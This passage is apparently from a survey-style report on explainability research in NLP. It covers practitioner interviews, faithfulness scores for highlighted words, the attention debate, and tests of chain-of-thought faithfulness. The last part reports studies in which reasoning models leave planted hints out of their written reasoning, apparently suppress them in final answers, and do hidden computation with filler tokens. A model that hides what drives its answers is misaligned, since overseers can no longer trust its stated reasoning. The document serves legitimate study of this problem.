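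To compare developers with other users, Calderon and Reichart compared papers in NLP and computer science with papers in other fields, such as medicine and economics. They acknowledge that this is only a rough way to separate the two groups, since some people who publish in medicine also develop models.

| Kind of explanation | NLP (1,495 papers) | Other fields (514 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, excluding LIME and SHAP | 32.8% | 39.0% |
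| LIME or SHAP | 4.3% | 9.6% |
| Rationales and chains of thought | 14.8% | 15.0% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 11.2% | 1.8% |

SHAP is a popular method for estimating Shapley values. Papers outside NLP used SHAP or LIME more than twice as often as NLP papers did, and they rarely studied the internal parts of models. Calderon and Reichart conclude that non-developers care less about a model's internals and more about how its inputs affect its outputs.

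Calderon and Reichart suggest that many researchers outside NLP choose LIME and SHAP partly because the methods are familiar and come with convenient, well-documented software. If so, the share of papers using these methods partly reflects how easy the software is to install. Convenience may also partly explain the use of written explanations, which anyone can get by asking a language model. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models, 48.7% of those outside NLP relied on written explanations, compared with 30.8% of those in NLP. Calderon and Reichart find this rapid adoption concerning because researchers still dispute whether such explanations are faithful.

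Gemini was not asked why a paper's authors wanted an explanation. The counts therefore show which methods researchers use, but not how many of the 2,009 papers have trust as a goal or how common each of the four perspectives is.

### Six years of a workshop on trust

The Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing (TrustNLP) has met every year since 2021. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) assigned one or more topics to each of the 144 papers in its proceedings. Many of these researchers had edited the proceedings.

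One of the researchers labeled every paper from its title and abstract. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon Nova Lite 2.0, independently did the same with the same instructions. All three agreed completely on 87 papers, and the researcher then reviewed the other 57 and made the final decisions. For explainability, Cohen's kappa between the researcher and the two models was 0.74 and 0.65. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance.) This agreement is fairly good, but the final labels depend heavily on one person's judgement.

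| Topic | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Robustness to attacks and altered inputs | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

Explainability papers fell from 56% of the workshop's papers in 2021–2022 to 7% in 2023, then partly recovered to 32% in 2026. The workshop grew over the same period, from eight papers in each of its first two years to 28 in 2023 and 41 in 2026. The 2026 share is based on the 13 explainability papers in the paper's table, but its description of that year's workshop gives 11, which would make the share 27%.

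Gupta and colleagues argue that the meaning of trust changed between 2021 and 2026. In 2021 and 2022, they write, trust was "fundamentally about transparency of decisions". After ChatGPT appeared, researchers asked whether a model's answers were true and stayed the same when someone reworded the question. By 2025 and 2026, the concern was control, meaning whether people could constrain a model's behaviour even under attack. Explainability returned in 2026, mainly through research on model internals.

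The counts fit this account of what researchers worked on, and the topics resembled those of about 2,000 papers on trust at four larger NLP conferences. But the counts are weak evidence that the word "trust" changed its meaning, because Gupta and colleagues chose the topics themselves and did not count what each paper said about trust. Perhaps researchers always thought that trusting a model meant expecting it to satisfy some contract, and chatbots made new contracts important. Fewer people had reason to worry about truthfulness in 2021, because a sentiment classifier, for example, cannot invent a court case.

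### What practitioners say they want

Interviewers can ask people about their motives directly, but they reach far fewer people. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15, from nine countries, between December 2023 and September 2024. They describe the group as ten people from industry and five from universities, but elsewhere they give the numbers as nine and six, perhaps because one of the ten worked at a research lab.

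Dhaini and colleagues sorted the motives for explaining models into justification, control, improvement and discovery. Thirteen of the 15 people wanted explanations at least partly for justification, and six of these mentioned the trust of users or other stakeholders. The other two wanted only control, one to debug models and one to ensure accountability. The categories are loose, because the paper's text describes three people as wanting to debug models but its table lists them only under justification.

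"Justification" also covers several aims, such as helping people understand a prediction, complying with regulations and winning over a client. A data scientist at a consultancy wanted explanations to "remove the blockage of the AI implementations and reassure the clients". The aim there is to get clients to accept AI, which they could do even if their trust in it weren't warranted.

The interviewees built or studied NLP systems, so when they said that users needed explanations before trusting a model, they were mostly describing other people's attitudes. They may well be right, since many of them deal with clients, but asking the clients would give better evidence, and observing what clients do would be better still. Dhaini and colleagues also recruited only people with experience of explainability or interpretability, so the interviews can't show how many NLP developers care about the subject.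 The researchers warn against generalising from percentages based on 15 people.

Seven interviewees said explainability had been a main requirement in their projects, five called it an additional feature, and three said their teams had not considered it. Most used SHAP, LIME or both. Only four thought their methods were sufficient for their goals.

The interviewees from industry gave several reasons why explanations are hard to use in practice. Clients may not understand explanations that are clear to engineers. Some methods are too slow to use while a customer waits, and the usual ones become impractical for very large models. Good explanations are harder to get for languages other than English, and the software for producing them is often poorly maintained. An NLP engineer may lack the medical knowledge to interpret an explanation of a model that processes medical texts. This is a serious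 problem for methods like LIME, which rely on the reader to recognise when a prediction was made for a bad reason.

The interviewees wanted explanations to be faithful and easy to understand, but they had no agreed way to tell whether an explanation was good. A client can tell an engineer whether an explanation is clear, but not whether it is faithful.

### What organisations did with explanations

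People may want explanations for one purpose and use them for another. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed roughly 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanations. They hoped explanations would help them debug models, notice when new data had drifted from the training data, pass internal audits and give customers reasons for decisions.

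The other 30 or so people described how their organisations already used explanations. The most common users were the engineers who built the models, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. In one case, software highlighted the words that had led a model to flag a review as malicious, so that a moderator could check the decision. Of the eight uses Bhatt and colleagues selected to list, five served engineers and none served the people affected by the models' decisions. In all eight, the organisations evaluated the explanations with calculations, such as checking whether the scores for individual features added up correctly.

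Most of the organisations hoped to explain predictions to end users eventually, but explanations often disagreed with experts' understanding, sometimes because the model had learned an accidental pattern. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others risked revealing private training data. An insurance company wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the method was slow and kept picking out a few very unusual drivers who influenced everybody's premiums. An ordinary driver would have learned little about her own premium from them.

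Many organisations treated expert judgement as the standard for a correct explanation. At some financial institutions, risk analysts checked that a model used the same features as a person would, a check that is only as reliable as their judgement. Explanations were not always meant to inform anyone. One research scientist said that managers had "strongly advised and marketed" explainability, and in some organisations it had become a formality.

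Bhatt and colleagues concluded that there was a gap between explainability in practice and the goal of transparency, because explanations mainly served people inside the organisation. Justification was the main motive in later interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, but this does not show that the gap has closed. Dhaini's team interviewed different people, asked mostly why they used explanations, and did not trace who finally read them.

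### Data scientists and their tools

Debugging should be the easiest aim to achieve because engineers know the most about their models, but even they can misuse explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists about the problems they met in their work, then watched 11 others look for similar problems in a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

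Kaur and colleagues planted four faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might do when filling in missing values. The model then predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38. Some participants examined a model using SHAP. The others used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each feature and can graph each effect.

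| Planted fault | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Wrong ages | 4 of 11 |
| The same type of employer listed under several names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |

Participants noticed a planted fault 11 times out of a possible 44, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They did better on two questions that didn't involve a planted fault. Ten participants doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and eight saw that 20 misclassified examples were too few to show how to improve the model.

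Participants missed most of the faults, but they rated their confidence that they understood the graphs at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted a tool partly because it was popular. But two made little use of the tool because it didn't give them the kind of explanation they expected.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They randomly chose about half to see graphs with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they paid some attention to the content. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, about two thirds rated it favourably.

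Every participant had an explanation tool, so neither study shows whether people would have trusted the model less without one. The data were also tables of facts about people rather than text. In LIME's tests, most people spotted the bad classifier, but its faults were easy to recognise, such as relying on snow to identify a wolf. The census results suggest that even specialists often miss a less obvious fault when an explanation shows it, and may make up a reason for it instead.

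### From a stated aim to a test

Suppose a developer at the shop highlights the most influential words in each review and says this will help the manager trust the classifier. The manager might ignore the highlighting, trust every label more, including the wrong ones, or learn which labels to trust. Researchers can't predict from the developer's motive which of these will happen, but they can use it to work out what they would have to measure, which is how the manager's trust in correct and incorrect labels changes.

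Many papers on explainable AI never test their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 such papers, including preprints, for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", and found 253 matches. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the rest had tested an explanation method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

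The title's claim is too strong, because the search could easily miss such tests. It covered only titles and abstracts, and its list of phrases did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. A paper that described its experiment only as "a user study with 200 participants" would have counted as having no such test. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which other scientists can check without testing the explanations on users. Suh and colleagues accept this point but think such papers are a small minority.

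One survey found that 0.7% of papers on explainable AI tested explanations with people. Even if that figure were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%. But smaller surveys that it cites found higher rates. About one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated explanations with users, as did 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Testing with people therefore seems to be uncommon, but probably not as rare as 0.7%.

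Their closer reading of the 237 relevant papers is more reliable, since three people scored each one. All of these papers contained a phrase suggesting human evaluation, but 109 had not tested their method with people. Some of the 109 claimed that the method was explainable by design. Others compared its output with labels people had provided earlier, which can show that an explanation resembles a human one but not that anybody understands it.

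Some of the 128 papers with human tests also provided little evidence. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they thought a method was explainable, or had them compare its explanations with obviously worse ones, such as explanations with grammatical errors. These tests measure plausibility at best.

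## Tests of whether highlighted words reflect the model

For explanations to justify trust, they must be faithful as well as plausible. If the highlighted words in a review persuade the shop's manager that her classifier reasons sensibly, but it actually used other words, her trust is unwarranted even if the classifier is good. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg give the more serious example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's reasoning. The defendant bears the consequences if that belief is wrong.

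### Why people cannot see faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People can't tell by looking whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they knew the reasoning they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the highlighted words with words that people have marked as good evidence has a similar flaw, because people mark the words the model should have used, which may not be the words it used. If a classifier labels a glowing review negative because it contains "support", a faithful explanation highlights "support", even though nobody would have marked it as evidence.

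Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues reset all of an image classifier's parameters, erasing everything it had learned. Many of the methods they tested still highlighted almost the same parts of each picture as before. The results often resembled those of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any information about the classifier. Because outlines also catch people's attention, the highlighting looked sensible whether or not it reflected the model.

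Measuring how well people do their work with the explanations also fails to show whether the highlighted words reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those outputs and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

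Like Rudin, Jacovi and Goldberg think that an explanation of a complex model will always be wrong somewhere. Researchers had been finding such failures in one method after another, which Jacovi and Goldberg considered unproductive. They wanted to know *how* faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. They left others to work out how to measure this.

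### Removing the highlighted words, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores that come in degrees. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its chosen label for a text x, and let r be the rationale, here the words that the explanation highlights. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the shop's classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.4 without the highlighted words and to 0.8 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that removing the highlighted words lowers the probability a lot. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the original output.

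An explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. If "died" and "nobody" are each enough to keep the probability at 0.9, highlighting only "died" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0. But comprehensiveness is also 0, because "nobody" remains after "died" is removed. Highlighting the whole review would do well on both scores, so a fair comparison must have every method highlight the same number of words. DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and average the changes in probability.

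Their benchmark contains seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. On film reviews, four ways of ranking the words gave these results for the same model:

| Ranking | Match with people's passages (1 is perfect) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
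| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's ranking matched the words people marked hardly better than a random ranking did, but removing its top words changed the output most. Attention's ranking matched the marked words best. Across all seven datasets, attention matched people best on five, and LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six. On a fact-checking dataset, attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, against 0.034 for a random ranking. This is good evidence that, in practice, a plausible explanation may not be faithful, but a test that deletes words probably favours LIME, as it did in the experiment with simulated users.

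### Texts that nobody would write

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, like LIME, rely on deleting words, which leaves broken sentences unlike the complete texts in the training data. If the output changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may behave unpredictably on such sentences. Neither score can distinguish these causes. The problem is often worse for sufficiency, since the model may see only a few words of a long document.

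In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called "remove and retrain". Researchers delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, train the model again on the reduced data, and measure how much worse it does. The reduced inputs then resemble the model's training data, but the retrained model is different from the original. Once "died" is deleted from the training reviews, the new classifier can learn to use "nobody" instead, so the test is better at measuring which words carry information than which words the original classifier used.

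Developers can also include altered texts in a model's training from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of the definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effect of altering the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included such alterations. By this definition, deletion methods fail on an ordinary model because its training did not include texts with words missing. Gradient methods fail because they measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which may not predict the effect of removing a whole word. The definition is sensible for people who train their own models, but customers of somebody else's model cannot make it meet the training requirement.

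Models that write text raise a further difficulty. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) used biographies to test methods for finding the source sentences behind a generated sentence. Removing the identified sentences had only a limited effect, because the models could write plausible text from memory. For example, a model can write that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw even if its source text doesn't mention it. As with "died" and "nobody", the evidence is duplicated, but here one copy is inside the model, so highlighting the input cannot show it.

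### The dispute over attention

Some researchers thought that attention, whose ranking of words agreed best with people in ERASER, didn't need to be tested for faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) treated explanations built into a model as completely faithful and gave attention as an example. Jacovi and Goldberg objected to this kind of reasoning because the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" has to be checked.

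The dispute concerned models that turn each word t into a list of numbers, h_t, and give it an attention weight, α_t. The weights add up to 1, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum:

h = Σ α_t · h_t

Most of these models were BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions and mix information from the surrounding words into each h_t. If the numbers for "waste" get by far the largest weight in a film review, the model may therefore be relying on something it picked up elsewhere in the sentence. The weight alone does not show that the model called the review negative because of "waste".

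Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with two other measures of importance, gradients and the effect of deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives some of the classification results, with a range where the two classes differed.

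| Dataset | Attention and gradients (BiLSTM) | Attention and deletion (BiLSTM) | Attention and gradients (simpler model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey messages | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

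The simpler model processes each word separately, so each attention weight belongs to a single word, and its attention agrees much better with gradients and deletion. This supports the idea that mixing information between words causes the poor agreement. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and deletion are not ground truth either, and that a long text contains many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and deletion, and on every dataset except one, those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with deletion.

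They then tested whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. Keeping the rest of the model fixed, they shuffled the weights 100 times per text, and the output often hardly changed. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, they could move the attention from "waste" to "was" and still get a 0.01 probability of "positive". The two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction. They easily found such alternatives on most datasets. The main exception was for patients whom the model judged to have diabetes, probably because a few words in the records reveal the diagnosis.

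Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but not their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had shuffled the weights, or searched for new ones, separately for each text, bypassing the trained component that normally computes them. An IMDB review averages 179 words and the output is a single number, so unsurprisingly many sets of weights give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

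Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. To see whether the models needed attention at all, they gave every word the same weight. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the baseball and hockey messages. It makes little sense to look for explanations in a component that the model can do without, so they dropped both datasets. The baseball and hockey messages had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations in text classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies from the starting point alone. It varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative attention weights found there less impressive.

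Next they trained a complete rival model to imitate the original's outputs with different attention. For each text, training minimised

(difference in output) − λ · (difference in attention)

where a larger λ pushes the attention further away. On IMDB, a rival matched the original's F1 score (0.906 against 0.902) and its outputs differed by only 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. So alternatives exist even when a real model has to produce them. They usually cost more in changed outputs than the search text by text had suggested, although on a set of short film-review sentences they cost almost nothing.

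Finally, they gave attention weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation, and measured how well it could classify texts with them:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
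| Rival's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's attention weights helped the simple model most on three datasets and practically tied for most helpful on the fourth, so they aren't arbitrary. The rival model's attention did badly on every dataset except anaemia. However, the test shows only that the weights pick out words useful for the task. A doctor's list of telling words would probably help the simple model too, but it wouldn't describe how the original model reached its predictions.

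Much of the original criticism therefore still holds. In these models, attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, and very different weights could accompany the same outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that this should make anyone cautious about looking to attention for the one faithful explanation. The suggestion that attention weights are meaningless did not hold up. A developer can use them to form a guess about a model, but should not tell a customer that the model decided as it did because it attended to "waste".

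*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommended that people who want faithful scores for input words use methods designed to produce them, such as gradients or LIME, instead of attention. The ERASER results support this recommendation, but it assumes that those methods give clear results.

### When the methods disagree

Methods for highlighting influential words often contradict each other. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal in which one explanation counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against the refusal.

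Krishna and colleagues defined measurements based on the complaints. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top k words that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* also requires each word to be in the same position. Suppose one method's top three words for the battery review are "died", "nobody" and "week", and another's are "battery", "died" and "nobody". Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 0, because no word has the same position in both lists.

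One study trained a classifier on news articles and compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, from six explanation methods. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. Gradient methods agreed more with each other, and one pair shared 61% of their top words. Agreement was lower on text than on tabular data, perhaps because a text has more features to rank.

Gradients, deletion and Shapley values measure different things, so they can disagree about the same model and all be right. This becomes a problem when software presents each of their results as "the most important words". In a further study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A manager who picks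 the explanation she likes best is choosing the one that seems most plausible to her.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare people from choosing between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Developers who adopt it would still need a separate test of faithfulness.

### Tests on large language models

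The attention dispute was about small models with one layer of attention. Large language models have many layers, each with many attention heads, and researchers have kept inventing ways to score the words in their prompts. Most of the recent evidence about these methods comes from their inventors. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its methods beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports wins in all 40 comparisons on two of its datasets. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also reports that its new method came first, including in remove-and-retrain tests for which it gives no figures.

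These results may all be correct, but they don't show which method is best, because the papers used different datasets and different versions of the removal test. Readers also can't simply compare the scores. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which applied the two ERASER scores and two other tests to six models, warns that the size of one of these scores depends on how strongly researchers disturb the input. Some tests also don't distinguish between the methods. In *DePass* (2025), all the methods did about equally well on sufficiency, partly because most of them ranked the few crucial words near the top.

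In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a different property: whether an explanation stays the same when someone makes a typo or rephrases a sentence. This matters to companies that keep explanations for auditors. They scored words by deleting them one at a time, which works even when a company can only send texts to a model and read the outputs. Their measure, the *flip rate*, is the share of texts whose top word changes after a small edit. They tested six models on 200 texts from each of three datasets of reviews and news, with 18 kinds and strengths of edit, for a total of 64,800 cases.

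| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 |

The two small models almost always kept their label after an edit, but the top word changed in nearly half the cases. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the business software company Workday, saw auditors object to the small models' explanations in human resources and finance screening because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a warning. The larger models' explanations were much steadier, but the researchers estimate that one from the largest model costs 636 times as much as one from BERT.

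Replacing words with synonyms, or translating a text into German and back, changed the top word in only about 2–3% of cases for small and large models alike. Deleting a fifth of the words at random changed it in 83% of cases for the small models and 20% for the large ones. Some of those changes are appropriate, because the deletion will often remove the top word itself. The comparison also can't show whether size or design caused the difference between the models, because all the small ones were encoders, which analyse a whole text at once, and all the large ones were decoders, which generate text word by word.

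According to Jacovi and Goldberg, such tests assume that if a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, its reasoning was probably similar, so the explanations should be too. If an explanation flips, that is a reason to doubt it. But the assumption can fail. If a typo in "died" makes a classifier rely on "nobody" instead, a faithful explanation has to change even though the label stays the same. An explanation can also be stable and still wrong, as with repeated runs of LIME. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say that stability should complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them.

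Zhang and colleagues' method could produce explanations that are stable but uninformative. A large model may be so certain of a label that deleting any one word makes no measurable difference. Every word then scores zero, and the researchers settled ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost word. With that rule, the explanation would be the first word of the text before and after almost any edit. They considered whether very confident models might distort their results, but they checked this only by looking at cases where the label stayed the same, which would not remove these ties. They do not say how often ties occurred. Counting them would help, and so would measuring the comprehensiveness of the top words on the same texts, since a word chosen only by the tie rule would score zero.

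## Tests of whether written reasoning and internal analysis reveal how a model works

A language model can write an explanation of its own output in ordinary prose. Suppose the shop replaces its classifier with a chatbot. The manager pastes in the battery review, gets the label "negative", asks why, and gets a clear reason that she needs no training to follow. But the chatbot produced that explanation the way it produces all its text, by predicting likely next words. People wrote most of the text it learned from, so a likely explanation is one that a person might have given, and it may not describe what produced the label.

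A chain of thought looks more promising than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before the answer and then takes it as input, so it can influence the answer. Researchers have tested whether it does, and whether it leaves out other influences.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias hidden in the prompt. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that the models then often chose that letter for the new question, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The pattern never appeared in the written reasoning, which contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

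Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, extended the idea in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. The score is:

acknowledgement rate = (cases where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning mentions it) / (all cases where the hint changed the answer)

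Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought is not necessarily complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of those runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

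For DeepSeek-R1, Young's figure was 74.8%, almost double Chen's. Barez and colleagues cite a third test, by Chua and Evans, that gives 59%. One reason for such differences is that each chain of thought has to be judged, usually by another language model, on whether it acknowledges the hint. When Young applied three ways of judging to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rate also depends on the kind of hint. In a test on logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. An acknowledgement rate therefore describes a model together with a set of hints and a way of judging, and 74.8% is not the share of the model's reasoning that users can believe.

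What users see may also be less complete than what researchers test. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress them. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most things. A user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. Users of many commercial models now see a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, so outsiders can test only the summary.

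### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

In another kind of test, researchers edit the chain of thought. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks from a model with 175 billion parameters. They then cut the chains short, inserted mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with rows of dots.

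In one multiple-choice question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. In its written reasoning, the model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and got 7.2%, which is correct. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue. It got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case the answer depended on the written steps.

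On other tasks, the answer hardly depended on the reasoning. The dependence scores below measure how often the answer changed when the researchers cut the reasoning off or inserted a mistake at different points. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence (cut short) | Dependence (mistake added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
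| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model could answer the easy science questions without written reasoning, so the reasoning it wrote made almost no difference to its answers. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning in most tasks, perhaps because they could do more without it.

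Neither outcome settles whether the reasoning is faithful. As Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning that doesn't affect the answer could still correctly describe how the model reached it, and reasoning that does affect the answer can leave out an important cause. In Turpin's experiment, the hidden pattern may have led the model to write an argument for the wrong letter, which it then followed. If so, editing that argument would have changed the answer, and the reasoning would have passed Lanham's test without mentioning the pattern.

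Researchers used the rows of dots to test whether a model could use the extra computation that comes with a longer text to do useful work that the text doesn't show. In 2023 the dots didn't improve accuracy, which was reassuring, but that result no longer holds in general. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that many recent models do better with meaningless filler, so these models can evidently do some of their work without writing it down. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 percentage points on the first task, though the way the researchers had to test it may have biased the result.

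### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They make this point because many researchers assume otherwise. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

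Barez and colleagues note that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, does many things at once, while a text has to present steps one after another. To divide 24 by 3, a model may recall a memorised fact and calculate the result at the same time, but a single sequence of steps will describe at most one of these routes. They also point to silent corrections. In one case, the written reasoning gave the longest side of a triangle as 16, but a later step used the correct value, 13, without comment. If the other sides are 5 and 12, using 16 would give a perimeter of 33, but the model's answer would be 30.

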